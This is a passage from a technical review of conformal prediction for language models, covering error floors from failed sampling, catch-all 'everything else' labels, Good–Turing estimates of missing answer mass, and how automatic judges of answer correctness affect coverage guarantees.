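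If the kitchen planner's developer draws 20 samples per prompt, discards the prompts where sampling failed, and calibrates the filter to a 10% error rate, the planner will miss in 10% of the cases where sampling succeeds. Sampling fails in 15.1% of cases, so the total error rate is 0.151 + 0.849 × 0.10, or 23.6%. The statement "90% coverage, given that an admissible answer was sampled" is true, but users can't apply it, because they don't know whether any of the 20 answers is admissible, which is much of what the prediction set is meant to tell them.

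TRON calibrates the number of samples, but only on prompts that eventually produce an admissible answer. Wang and colleagues tested it on all prompts, including those for which the model never produced an admissible answer within the sampling cap. On TriviaQA with OpenChat-3.5 and a target error rate of 3%, TRON's sampling stage failed to produce an admissible answer for more than 6% of questions. This result does not refute TRON's theorem, because the test violates its assumption, but it shows how far the error can exceed the target in ordinary use, where the assumption rarely holds.

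The discarded prompts are the hardest for the model, not a random selection. When the model does produce an admissible answer to a similarly hard prompt, that answer tends to have a low score. A threshold set mostly on easy prompts can look strict and still be accurate for the prompts that remain in the calibration set, but the coverage figure omits the users who got no admissible candidate.

### Keeping the failed prompts in calibration

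MiRD, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, reports two kinds of miss separately. Either the model never sampled an admissible answer, or it sampled one and the filter removed it:

P(miss) = P(never sampled) + P(removed, given that it was sampled) × P(sampled).

For the first term, MiRD uses the estimate (failures + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration prompts. The minimum risk level lacks the added 1. With 12 failures in 100 prompts, the estimate is 0.129, while the Clopper–Pearson bound that SAFER would use is about 0.19. Hu and colleagues describe their bound as tighter, but the two guarantees differ. The estimate is at least as high as the true failure rate on average over calibration sets, but may well be lower for any single set. The Clopper–Pearson bound is at least as high as the true rate for 95% of calibration sets.

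In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the estimate was very close to the measured failure rate. For Llama 3.1 8B with five samples, for example, the estimate was 17.82% and the measured rate was 17.79%. The design makes such a match almost inevitable, because they randomly split the same 8,000 questions into two halves 500 times and averaged the results, which gives both halves practically the same average failure rate. The remaining difference comes from the added 1, which raises the estimate by at most 0.025 percentage points with 4,000 calibration questions.

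MiRD's filter needs a score for every calibration prompt, including those without an admissible sample. MiRD can always compute this score because the reference answer is known during calibration. The score is one minus the share of samples that have the same meaning as the reference, so a prompt with no matching sample gets a score of 1, the highest possible value.

In the earlier example of 100 calibration prompts with 12 failures, if the filter's error rate is 20%, the threshold is the score at position ⌈101 × 0.8⌉ = 81. The failures occupy the top 12 positions, so this is also the 81st score among the 88 successful prompts. A method that dropped the failures would use position ⌈89 × 0.8⌉ = 72 of those 88. Keeping the failures therefore raises the threshold, and the resulting sets contain everything the other method's sets would, and sometimes more. At an error rate of 10%, the position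 is 91, which is among the failures, so the threshold is 1 and the filter removes nothing.

The formal proof also assumes that, among prompts where sampling succeeded, the score of the best admissible sample is exchangeable with the reference scores of all the calibration prompts. This can't be exactly true with this score, because failures in the calibration set score 1 and a successful prompt never does. But those failures can only raise the threshold, and Hu and colleagues give the simpler argument that a higher threshold can only add answers, so it cannot reduce coverage.

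This safety makes the combined bound looser, because the bound counts the failures twice. In the example, the threshold at position 81 excludes at most 7 of the 88 successful prompts, which together with the 12 failures gives at most 19 misses in 100. By the usual counting argument, the total error rate for new prompts is then about 20%. MiRD's sharper bound for the total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.129, or 30%. It counts the failures in the sampling term, although they have already raised the filter's threshold. Su and colleagues' frequency-based method gives failed calibration prompts an infinite score, which has the same effect on the threshold, and treats α as the total error rate. This works as long as failures are rare enough for the threshold to stay below the maximum.

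Across eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, MiRD's total error rate on TriviaQA stayed below both versions of its bound. Its filter also removed fewer admissible answers than ConU's at the same setting, as expected from its higher threshold. Hu and colleagues called a question hard if the model's top candidate was wrong. With Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the difference in set size between hard and easy questions was larger for MiRD than for ConU. The size of a MiRD set is therefore a better signal of difficulty, but there are more answers to read.

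### Predicting which prompts will fail

A guarantee that depends on sampling success would be more useful if a program could predict which prompts sampling will succeed on. Azizi calls a prompt matchable if one of the sampled answers matches its reference answer, and tries to predict matchability from the question alone.

Azizi's method, CAELUM, has a model rephrase or clarify each question in five ways and write ten answers to each version. A program groups the 50 answers by meaning, and the prediction set consists of some of these groups. In its basic form, the guarantee is conditional, like those of the earlier methods. If calibration uses only matchable prompts, coverage among such prompts is at least 1 − α. Azizi notes that coverage over all prompts therefore can never exceed the share of matchable ones.

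He measured that share for three open models with up to about 9 billion parameters on six datasets, with a coverage target of 90%. It ranged from 20.7% for Gemma-4-E4B on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, to 100% for Qwen3-8B on a set of ambiguous instructions. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, it was below 90%, so no threshold could have reached the target. The measured coverage equalled the share of matchable prompts in all but two combinations, so practically all the misses occurred because the model had not sampled a matching answer.

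More samples of the same kind would probably not have helped much. On SimpleQA, Gemma's prediction sets contained only 1.7 different answers on average, even though the calibrated threshold accepted nearly every sampled answer. Most of the 50 samples must have been repeats of the same few answers, usually wrong ones. Azizi sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a higher temperature would make the answers more varied but would not give the model knowledge it lacks.

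A larger model helps only modestly. With the same questions and number of samples, the share of matchable prompts rose from 61.1% with Qwen3-8B to 66.0% with Qwen3-32B. Even the larger model reached only 36.6% on SimpleQA. Adding samples from a different model would also have limited benefit, because the models tend to fail on the same questions. Two models agreed on whether a question was matchable 81% of the time, compared with the 50% to 53% expected if their failures were independent. All these models are small by current standards. Stronger models would have lower achievable error rates on the same questions but would face the same problem on harder ones.

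To make the condition observable, Azizi trains a simple classifier on a separate part of the data. It sees only the question, and predicts whether the model will sample a matching answer. Calibration then uses the prompts that the classifier accepts, and the guarantee applies to new prompts that it accepts. The classifier makes mistakes, and they enter the guarantee as a penalty. Let ρ be the share of accepted prompts that are in fact not matchable. Then

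1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage among accepted prompts ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper limit holds because a set can't cover an answer that the model never sampled. For the lower limit, calibration gives unmatchable prompts the highest score, and the standard counting argument shows that at least 1 − α of new accepted prompts score at or below the threshold. If the threshold is at its maximum, unmatchable prompts also pass it, although their sets contain no correct answer. They make up at most a share ρ of new accepted prompts, so the bound subtracts ρ.

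Suppose the kitchen planner's classifier accepts 85 of 100 instructions, but 5 of those 85 involve the unknown appliance. Then ρ is 5/85, or 5.9%. With α = 10%, coverage among accepted instructions is between 84.1% and 94.1%. The developer can observe which instructions this guarantee applies to, and the robot can pass the other 15 to a person. If ρ were above 10%, the upper limit would fall below the 90% target, making it unreachable even among accepted instructions.

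This was the usual situation in Azizi's experiments. Coverage averaged 74% among accepted prompts and 65% overall, against a target of 90%. The two inequalities imply that roughly 16% to 26% of the accepted prompts were not matchable. The classifier was only modestly able to tell matchable prompts from the rest, with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures come from the 78 of 120 evaluations in which the classifier was usable. In the others, its AUC was below 0.55 or the data contained only one kind of prompt, and Azizi substituted the true labels for its predictions. Including these evaluations raises coverage to 83%, but a deployed system would not have the true labels.

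Selecting prompts produced the largest gains on PopQA, which asks about entities that vary widely in popularity. It raised average coverage on PopQA by 20 percentage points over five models, but 19 of the 20 evaluations still failed Azizi's check of whether coverage was close enough to the target.

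## Adding an answer that stands for everything not generated

The error floor limits any prediction set built only from samples. A method can get below it by adding a catch-all label that stands for every answer the model did not generate. The correct label is an admissible answer if the samples include one, and the catch-all label otherwise. Every input then has a correct label that the set can contain, so split conformal prediction can reach any target error rate.

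Coverage of this kind can be worth very little. A program that always returns its samples plus the catch-all option has 100% coverage on any task with any model, and its users learn nothing from the extra label. It helps to split coverage into two parts:

P(set contains a correct label) = P(set contains an admissible answer) + P(no sample is admissible and the set contains the catch-all option).

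The first part is coverage by a named answer, which the error floor still limits. The kitchen planner's floor is about 15%, so named answers can cover at most about 85% of cases. To reach a 95% target, the catch-all option must cover at least another ten percentage points or so.

### The catch-all option in KnowNo

Ren and colleagues intend KnowNo's four written options to represent the meanings to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the catch-all option to cover the rest. The model also assigns a probability to the catch-all letter, so the estimate of whether something is missing comes from the model itself.

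KnowNo counts a success when the user supplies the missing action, so the guarantee can hold even if the user does all the planning. Suppose a planner wrote four useless options every time and gave the catch-all option a probability of 0.9. The prediction set would always contain the catch-all option, the user would dictate every step, and the success rate would be 100%.

When a prediction set has only one member, Ren and colleagues have the robot execute it. They state no exception for a set that contains only the catch-all option, which the robot can't execute. The guarantee of task success covers this case only if the robot asks the person, so an implementation should ask, as Yuan and colleagues' planner does when only "none of the above" remains.

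Ren and colleagues do not report how often the catch-all option was the correct label. The results of the kitchen experiment also don't show how often the user picked a written option rather than having to supply the action. Picking an option only requires choosing between, say, two drawers, while supplying the action requires the user to know what the robot should do and describe it.

An unnecessary catch-all option also wastes the user's time. Simple Set, the uncalibrated method, returned the bottled tea and the catch-all option for "Bring me something to drink", and the apple and the catch-all option for "Bring me a fruit". In both cases the robot would have asked a needless question, whereas KnowNo's set contained a single acceptable item.

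### Treating the catch-all option as a cost

A question-answering system may have nobody available to supply a missing answer, so Noorani and colleagues try to use the catch-all label, which they call "everything else", as rarely as possible. Their method is Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), where a "query oracle" is a model that a user can sample but not inspect.

CPQ must decide how many samples to draw for each prompt and which labels to return. Noorani and colleagues optimise these separately, so the combined solution only approximates the best one. To derive both solutions, they also assume that the model's distribution of answers equals the true one. This assumption matters a great deal in practice, but the coverage guarantee does not depend on it.

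The sampling problem is to spend a limited budget where it is most useful. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y for a given prompt. The missing mass is the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. After t samples, its expected value is

θ(t) = Σ p(y) × (1 − p(y))ᵗ,

because an answer contributes its probability only if all t samples missed it. The first problem is then:

minimise the average of θ(T) over prompts, subject to an average number of samples T of at most B.

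One more sample changes the missing mass by

Δ(t) = θ(t + 1) − θ(t) = −Σ p(y)² × (1 − p(y))ᵗ.

This change is negative and shrinks toward zero with every sample. If the last sample on one prompt reduced the missing mass by 0.01, and another sample on a second prompt would reduce it by 0.05, moving a sample from the first to the second lowers the average without adding samples. In the best allocation no such move is possible, so all prompts share one threshold β. The program samples each prompt until another sample would reduce its missing mass by less than β.

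The second problem concerns the choice of labels once the samples are in hand:

minimise the average of λ × (1 if the set contains the catch-all option, otherwise 0) + (number of named answers), subject to coverage of at least 1 − α.

The weight λ is the price of a catch-all option, measured in named answers. Including a named answer costs 1 and adds p(y) to coverage, while including the catch-all option costs λ and adds the missing mass. The cheapest way to reach the target is to include labels in order of coverage per unit of cost. When λ is very large, every named answer comes before any catch-all option, and a simple score gives the same order:

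S(y) = 1 − p(y) for an answer among the samples,

S(catch-all) = 2 − missing mass.

Choosing a large λ implies that users would rather have twenty improbable answers than two answers and a warning that the right one may be missing. Noorani and colleagues argue that a large set of named answers is more informative than a small one with the catch-all option. That seems reasonable for short answers, which are quick to check, but less so for X-ray reports.

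### Estimating the missing mass from repeated answers

The true probabilities are unknown, so CPQ estimates the missing mass from the samples, after a program has grouped answers with the same meaning. It uses a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the probability of unseen species, now known as the Good–Turing estimator. If N₁ is the number of answers that occur exactly once among t samples, then

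estimated missing mass = N₁ / t.

Suppose ten samples contain five different answers, with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three answers occur once, so the estimate is 3/10. An answer that occurs once could easily not have occurred at all, so when there are many such answers, others like them probably remain unseen. With t samples, the expected number of answers that occur once is Σ t × p(y) × (1 − p(y))ᵗ⁻¹, and dividing it by t gives exactly the expected missing mass after t − 1 samples. On average, the estimate is therefore too high for t samples, by at most 1/t.

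For the change in missing mass, Noorani and colleagues derive a new estimate from N₂, the number of answers that occur exactly twice:

estimated change = −2N₂ / t².

In the example, one answer occurs twice, so the estimate is −2/100, or −0.02. An eleventh sample should reduce the missing mass from about 0.30 to 0.28. The exact formula has (t + 1)(t + 2) in the denominator and uses the count after t + 2 samples. Replacing these with t² and the current count assumes that t is large. With ten samples, the exact denominator would give −0.015 instead of −0.02.

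The two estimates can point in different directions, as four possible outcomes of ten samples show:

| Counts of the different answers | Estimated missing mass | Estimated change from one more sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | −0.02 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| ten answers, once each | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of −0.05, sampling continues only for the second prompt, although its missing mass is lower than that of the first. Sampling stops for the third prompt because so much missing mass remains, spread over so many answers, that one more sample would hardly reduce it. It stops for the fourth because there seems to be nothing left to find.

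The stopping rule as printed is inconsistent. The theorem implies that sampling should stop when the change rises above β (gets closer to zero), but the algorithm stops when the change is at or below β. As written, the algorithm would stop after two identical answers, when the estimated change is −0.5, and would continue indefinitely if all answers differed. The theorem's version fails too, because it would always stop after one sample, when no answer has occurred twice and the estimated change is 0. A working program needs a minimum number of samples, and it is unclear which version the experiments used.

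The Good–Turing formula for answers already seen also fails on small samples. It estimates the probability of an answer that has occurred r times as (r + 1)/t × Nᵣ₊₁/Nᵣ. In the example, it gives the answer that occurred five times a probability of zero, because no answer occurred six times. In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues instead scaled the observed frequencies so that they and the missing mass add up to 1. The five answers then have probabilities of 0.35, 0.14, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07, and the catch-all option has 0.30. The scores are 0.65, 0.86, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.93 for the five answers and 1.70 for the catch-all option.

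### When the catch-all option enters a set

Calibration follows the standard procedure. If none of the sampled answers to a calibration prompt is correct, the catch-all option is treated as the correct label. The usual guarantee therefore holds no matter how poor the probability estimates are.

Sampled answers score below 1, and the catch-all option scores between 1 and 2. If the calibrated threshold is below 1, no set contains the catch-all option. If it is above 1, every set contains all the answers sampled for its prompt, and some sets also contain the catch-all option.

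With 100 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If sampling failed on nine prompts or fewer, that score belongs to a named answer and the catch-all option is never used. If it failed on ten or more, the threshold is above 1. The catch-all option therefore appears once the calibration failure rate exceeds roughly α, and it is added first for the prompts with the highest estimated missing mass.

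The number of sets that include the catch-all option depends on how well the estimated missing mass identifies the failures. Suppose sampling failed on 15 of the 100 prompts, as it does for the kitchen planner. The failures occupy positions 86 to 100 in the ranked scores, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest failure score, and the catch-all option has to cover six of the 15 failures, or 40%. If every failure had a higher estimated missing mass than every success, 90% coverage would require adding the option to only 6% of sets. If the estimate were unrelated to failure, the same coverage would require adding it to 40% of sets.

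### The comparison with two earlier methods

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with conformal language modeling and SCOPE-Gen on three tasks. Geometric Shapes asks which shape a string of drawing commands describes, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and Date Understanding asks questions about calendars. They removed the multiple-choice options from tasks that had them. Llama-3 8B, an open model, answered the questions about shapes and dates, and Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, answered the mathematics problems. CPQ drew the same average number of samples as the earlier methods. The table gives coverage, followed by the share of sets with the catch-all option:

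| Task | Target coverage | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 93% / 70% | 93% / 61% | 95% / 16% |
| Geometric Shapes | 60% | 58% / 40% | 68% / 38% | 61% / 7% |
| Date Understanding | 70% | 68% / 32% | 78% / 51% | 71% / 25% |

CPQ used the catch-all option least in all three cases. The two methods it was compared with were not designed to have one. Noorani and colleagues added it so that those methods could reach targets below the error floor, and part of the difference may come from how they did so. On GSM8K with a target of 80%, conformal language modeling had the catch-all option in 48% of its sets, while CPQ and the other method never used it. The adapted version of conformal language modeling also fell below its target coverage in 13 of the 15 settings reported, whereas the original requires a safety margin that should put its average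 coverage above the target.

The experiments were small, with 300 mathematics problems and 250 questions in each of the other tasks. Half of the examples were used for calibration, including some for tuning the sampling rule. With 150 calibration problems and a 95% target, only six scores lie above the threshold, so a few hard problems determine how often the catch-all option appears. Across 50 random splits, CPQ's 16% on GSM8K had a spread of 14 percentage points.

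The advantage also depends on the target. The next table shows how often CPQ used the catch-all option at different coverage levels, with sample budgets that vary between levels:

| Target coverage | GSM8K | Geometric Shapes | Date Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | – | 7% | 6% |
| 70% | – | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 0% | 52% | 47% |
| 90% | 0% | 76% | 72% |
| 95% | 16% | – | – |
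| 97% | 48% | – | – |

At 90% target coverage on Geometric Shapes, CPQ used the catch-all option about as often as conformal language modeling, which included it in 77% of sets. On Date Understanding, conformal language modeling used it less often than CPQ (63%) but reached only 84% coverage. On these two tasks, a user who asks for 90% coverage gets a set containing "everything else" about three times out of four.

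These figures also allow a rough check of how well the missing mass identifies failures. On Geometric Shapes, CPQ needed no catch-all options at a 50% target and a few at 60%, so sampling probably failed on 40% to 50% of prompts. To reach 90% coverage, the catch-all option then has to cover 75% to 80% of those failures. CPQ did this by adding it to 76% of all sets, about as many as adding it at random would require. A perfect detector would need to add it to only 30% to 40% of sets. The calculation assumes a similar failure rate at every target, which is uncertain because the budgets vary, but Date Understanding gives nearly the same result.

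Noorani and colleagues write that CPQ removes other labels from a set when it has to include the catch-all option. The score can't cause this removal, since every named answer scores lower than the catch-all option. If the program did remove a correct answer that the model had sampled, the set would not contain the correct answer, because the catch-all option covers only answers outside the samples. The experiments would still count that set as a success, as they do any set with the catch-all option, and so would overstate coverage.

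### When the model repeats a wrong answer

Azizi gives an example in which the estimated missing mass is zero even though the model never generated the correct answer. The question is which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, and the correct answer is Amsterdam. Qwen3-8B answered Antwerp in 72% of its 50 samples and Madrid in the other 28%. Neither answer occurred exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 0, and the catch-all option gets the worst possible score of 2.

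The estimate is probably accurate as the chance that the model's next answer will be new, but a user needs the chance that the correct answer is not among the samples. The two are equal if the model's distribution equals the true one, as the derivation of CPQ assumes. However, a model with a mistaken belief can give the same wrong answer every time, which makes the estimate too low for the user's purpose. The estimate can also be too high. In the example with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.3, but the answer that occurred five times may well be correct, in which case the samples already include the correct answer.

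Coverage still holds because calibration uses the true answers. In the earlier example of 100 calibration prompts with 15 failures, suppose that on ten of the failures the model only repeated wrong answers, so the estimated missing mass is 0. These ten have a score of 2 and rank 91st to 100th. The threshold is then 2, and every future set contains the catch-all option. Coverage is 100%, more than the user asked for, and the catch-all option no longer distinguishes one prompt from another.

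If the model had repeated wrong answers on only nine of the 15, the threshold would be below 2. Prompts with scattered answers would get the catch-all option, and the nine prompts with repeated wrong answers would be the misses that the guarantee allows. For the museum question, the user would get a set containing Antwerp and Madrid, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Azizi tested how often this happens on 29 combinations of five open models and six datasets, with a 90% coverage target and 50 samples per question. CPQ's calibration added the catch-all option to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations. The table compares CPQ's calibration with other ways of deciding when to add the option. The AUC measures how well each signal separates questions whose correct answer is missing from the samples from the other questions.

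| Signal | AUC | Sets with the catch-all option | Share of those sets where the answer was absent | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing missing mass | 0.55 | 88% | 37% | 98.9% |
| CPQ's calibration | – | 85% | 38% | 98.7% |
| Spread of answers to the same wording | 0.70 | 51% | 48% | 91.8% |
| Trained detector | 0.78 | 46% | 57% | 92.4% |

The right answer was not among the generated answers for roughly a third of the questions, so a catch-all option that is justified 37% or 38% of the time carries almost no information. A program that used the missing mass to catch 90% of these cases would have to flag every question.

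The test is somewhat unfair to CPQ. Azizi did not use CPQ's adaptive sampling, and his samples came from several rewordings of each question, whereas the Good–Turing formula assumes independent samples from one distribution. His low sampling temperature also made repeated answers more common. But the weak result agrees with the rough calculation from CPQ's own experiments, which did use adaptive sampling.

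### Better estimates and better detectors

Sampling noise is another weakness of the missing mass, and Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can be noisy with very few samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general bound on the error of the Good–Turing estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error for N samples is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N).

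For ten samples and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.7, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. It drops below 1 at about 28 samples and reaches 0.1 at about 2,600. The bound covers the worst possible distribution, and typical errors are smaller. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) constructs an example of 15 answers in six groups, with counts of 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The true missing mass is 0.21, and the Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 0.20. But one favourable example does not show how large the error usually is, and the paper proposes its own estimator for small samples.

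Others have used the same counts to estimate how many different answers a model would give if sampled indefinitely. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts from the formula kn/(n − N₁), where k is the number of different answers among n samples. For the counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, this gives 5 × 10/7, or about seven, which suggests that about two answers have yet to appear. The paper combines this formula with another estimator to reduce the shortcomings of each. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines a Good–Turing estimate with information about how similar the answers are, and finds that most of the improvement comes when the number of samples is smallest.

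These refinements describe the model's own distribution more accurately, so they can help when its answers are scattered. For the museum question, even a perfect estimate of the model's missing mass might be close to zero.

Good–Turing estimation does not have this problem when the samples are true labels. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) covers classification where a new example may belong to a category absent from the data. It adds a "joker" label that stands for all unseen categories, and uses "conformal Good–Turing p-values" to test whether the new label is one of them. The counts come from the correct labels of past examples, which have the same distribution as the new label. CPQ instead counts the model's answers to one prompt, and the correct answer may have a very different distribution from those answers.

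A more direct approach is to learn from past failures to predict whether sampling has failed. A developer could use this prediction instead of the missing mass, because CPQ's coverage proof works with any score for the catch-all option. Azizi trains such a detector on 15 features, including the share of the two most common answers, how far the answers scatter within and between rewordings, how often the model refuses to answer, and a prediction from the question alone. He then sets the detector's threshold on held-out data so that total coverage reaches the target. In his comparison, this almost halved the use of the catch-all option while keeping coverage above 90%.

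The advantage may be smaller on new questions. For each combination of model and dataset, Azizi trained the detector on all the other combinations, which included the same questions answered by different models. Since models tend to fail on the same questions, the training data contained indirect information about the test questions. Even so, the detector added the catch-all option to 46% of sets, while a perfect detector would need to add it to roughly a quarter.

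A stronger model reduces the number of failures but does not make the remaining ones easier to spot. In a pilot with Qwen3.5-35B on three datasets of factual questions, the catch-all option raised average coverage from 69% to 98%. The option was in 82% of the prediction sets, but the correct answer was absent in only 36% of those. On SimpleQA, the model sampled the correct answer for 63% of the questions, but 97% of the prediction sets contained the catch-all option. The pilot had only 30 test questions per dataset.

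In other systems, the catch-all option is to decline to answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* examines what happens when a program uses up its sampling budget without finding a response that passes its filter. Coverage held in every setting tested when the program abstained in these cases, but fell below high targets in some settings when it returned a completely false response instead. The model and its samples were the same, so the difference came entirely from counting an abstention as covered.

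Azizi recommends reporting three figures for any method with a catch-all option: coverage by named answers, total coverage, and how often the option appears. For the trained detector these are 65%, 92% and 46%. A reader who sees only the 92% can't tell that the prediction sets contained a correct named answer for only 65% of questions.

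## How an answer is judged acceptable, and when two answers count as the same

Azizi's figure of 65% depends on an admission function, a program that decides whether a sampled answer matches the reference. Every other coverage figure and the guarantees also depend on such a function. The theorems limit how often a set lacks an answer that the function accepts, but they can't establish that the accepted answer is true or that the action is safe. Quach and colleagues separately assume that the function is a good proxy for quality.

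The function may also depend on chance. For example, whether an X-ray report passes depends on what one radiologist wrote, and another might have mentioned a different finding. The guarantee averages over such differences between references.

### The rules in use

The last two columns of this table give invented examples of how each rule can go wrong.

| Rule | Where it is used | A bad answer it could accept | A good answer it could reject |
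|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation | Trivia (Quach and colleagues), mathematics and dates (Noorani and colleagues) | "Georgia", meaning the US state instead of the country | "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy" |
| ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 | News summaries (Quach and colleagues) | A summary that leaves out a "not" | A summary in quite different words |
| The same 14 automatically extracted labels | X-ray reports (Quach and colleagues) | A report that names the wrong lung | A report that the labelling program misreads |
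| Sentence similarity above 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 | Six question-answering datasets (Li and colleagues) | An answer on the right topic with a wrong name | A correct answer with a long explanation |
| A language model as judge | A second look at rejected answers (Azizi) | A paraphrase with one detail changed | A correct answer in an unusual form |
| A human annotator | The labels for KnowNo's options | An option with an error the person overlooks | An option the person misunderstands |

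Word overlap is a poor test of whether an instruction is correct, just as it is a poor test of whether two instructions are duplicates. If the right action is "Put the sponge in the middle drawer", the sentence "Put the sponge in the top drawer" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.86, like the two bowl instructions earlier. "Open the middle drawer and put the sponge inside" describes the right action but scores only 0.38, because the longest word sequence it shares with the reference has three words. A cut-off of 0.35 accepts both sentences, and a cut-off of 0.5 accepts only the wrong one. Because the wrong sentence scores higher, no cut-off can accept only the right one. Quach and colleagues chose 0.35 by checking summaries by hand, so there is no particular reason to use it for other kinds of text.

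Azizi's program applies up to seven tests in turn and accepts an answer that passes any of them, so it is more lenient than any single test. One test passes if either the answer or the reference contains the other, so "York" matches "New York". Another accepts a ROUGE-L score above 0.15, so "Treaty of Paris" matches "Treaty of Versailles", with a score of 0.67. The last test accepts a cosine similarity above 0.4 between numerical representations of the two texts. Azizi calls this test permissive and warns that the rule as a whole can accept wrong answers and miss valid paraphrases.

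Quach and colleagues consider the most reliable judgments to be those of real users, or else the majority vote of annotators who have clear and consistent guidelines. If three annotators each err 10% of the time and independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because annotators tend to make the same mistakes on unclear cases. The main obstacle to using human judges is cost, so nearly all the experiments use programs instead.

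### A rule that is too strict

An automatic rule need not be perfect if all its errors are rejections. Let A be the ideal admission function and B a stricter one, with B(y) ≤ A(y) for every text y. This means that B never accepts an answer that A would reject. Quach and colleagues prove that calibrating with B preserves the guarantee for A:

1. If a set contains an answer that B accepts, A accepts that answer too.
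2. A set that misses under A therefore also misses under B.
3. The miss rate under A is therefore at most the miss rate under B, whatever thresholds the developer chooses.
4. Calibration keeps the miss rate under B at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, so the same holds for A.

Their example of a conservative rule is word-for-word agreement with the reference. ROUGE-L is not conservative, since "The court did approve the merger" scores 0.92 against "The court did not approve the merger". Agreement on 14 labels isn't conservative either, because a report can be wrong about something the labels don't record.

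A strict rule for accepting answers makes targets harder to reach. In the earlier example with 200 calibration prompts, a setting passes for a target of 10% if it misses on at most 12. Suppose a setting produces a set with no good answer on eight prompts, and on six others the strict rule rejects every good answer in the set. The developer counts 14 misses and has to discard the setting, although it actually missed on only 4% of the prompts.

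The proof can also fail when the set can include a catch-all option. If the strict rule rejects a good sampled answer and no other sample passes, calibration treats the catch-all option as the correct label. A set with only the catch-all option then counts as a success under B, but under A it misses the good answer. Step 1 fails because the success didn't come from an accepted answer. CPQ avoids this problem because it adds the catch-all option only to sets that already contain every sampled answer.

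### A rule that accepts bad answers

Wrong acceptances do weaken the guarantee. The exact relation is

true coverage = judged coverage − W + R,

where W is the share of inputs covered only by wrongly accepted answers, and R is the share whose sets contain a good answer although the judge accepted nothing. If judged coverage is 90% and W is 5%, true coverage is 85%, provided the judge never rejects a good answer. Wrong rejections could raise this figure, but a developer who knows only W can't rely on them. The guarantee that remains is 1 − α − W.

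Wrongly accepting a bad answer does no harm if the set also contains a good one. It does harm when the set contains only bad answers, and the judge then has many chances to err. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, independently of one another, will accept at least one of 20 with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Real errors are less independent, because a model often repeats the same wrong answer and a judge tends to give it the same verdict each time. Even so, a judge with a small error rate on single answers can have a large one on sets.

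The same errors make the error floor look lower than it is. With 20 samples, the kitchen planner has no admissible candidate on 15.1% of instructions. This judge would accept a bad candidate on a third of them, so the measured failure rate would be about 10%. A target of 12% would appear feasible, although it isn't. Drawing more samples would lower the measured rate further, partly because the judge would have more chances to accept a bad candidate.

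### How strictness changes the achievable error rate

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li and colleagues compare answers with references using a language model trained to rate the similarity of two sentences, and they test cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Stricter cut-offs generally raised the minimum risk level, their estimate of the error floor, and required larger sets to meet the same target. A stricter cut-off can't lower the error floor, because every answer that passes at 0.7 also passes at 0.5.

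How much the choice of judge matters depends on the data, but the effect can be large. In the MiRD experiments described earlier, changing the judge lowered the smaller Llama model's measured failure rate at 20 samples from 10.7% to 2.4%.

Li and colleagues also found that stricter cut-offs widened the gap between the accuracy of the model's most likely answer and the share of questions with at least one admissible sample. They take this as further support for returning sets. But part of the gap may be measurement error, because similarity scores are noisy and twenty answers have more chances than one to pass a cut-off by luck.

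Error rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same dataset. On TriviaQA, Quach and colleagues accept only an exact match, Li and colleagues accept an answer whose similarity is above a cut-off, and Azizi accepts an answer that passes any of his tests. A lower error rate in one of these papers could reflect a better model, a larger sampling budget or a more lenient rule.

### Checking an automatic judge against people

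A developer can get a guarantee about human judgement without having people label all the calibration data. The developer can use an automatic judge to help choose the thresholds on thousands of prompts, then have a person test only the chosen thresholds on new prompts. If the person reads the answer sets for 200 new prompts and finds at most 12 without a good answer, the usual binomial test shows with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 10%. This holds however bad the judge is, because the test doesn't use its verdicts, although a bad judge makes the chosen thresholds more likely to fail the test.

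The developer can also split a 10% limit on true misses into two parts, calibrating with the judge to a miss rate of 6% and using human checks to show that W, the share of prompts whose sets are covered only by wrong acceptances, is at most 4%. The person checking reads only the sets that the judge marks as covered, and can stop at the first good answer in each. If 74 prompts turn up no set covered only by wrong acceptances, W is below 4% with 95% confidence. If the judge's 6% limit also holds with 95% confidence, the 10% limit holds with at least 90% confidence. At that confidence, a direct human test on 74 prompts would allow only three misses, or 4%, so an accurate judge saves a good deal of human work.

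The saving shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse. If W is really about 2%, showing that it is below 4% takes around 300 human-checked prompts. With that many prompts, the direct test passes at an observed miss rate of about 7%, roughly what the combined method would allow, and it is simpler.

It is also possible to correct the measured rate. Let f be the probability that the judge approves a set with no good answer, and suppose that it never rejects a set with one. Then

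true miss rate = judged miss rate / (1 − f).

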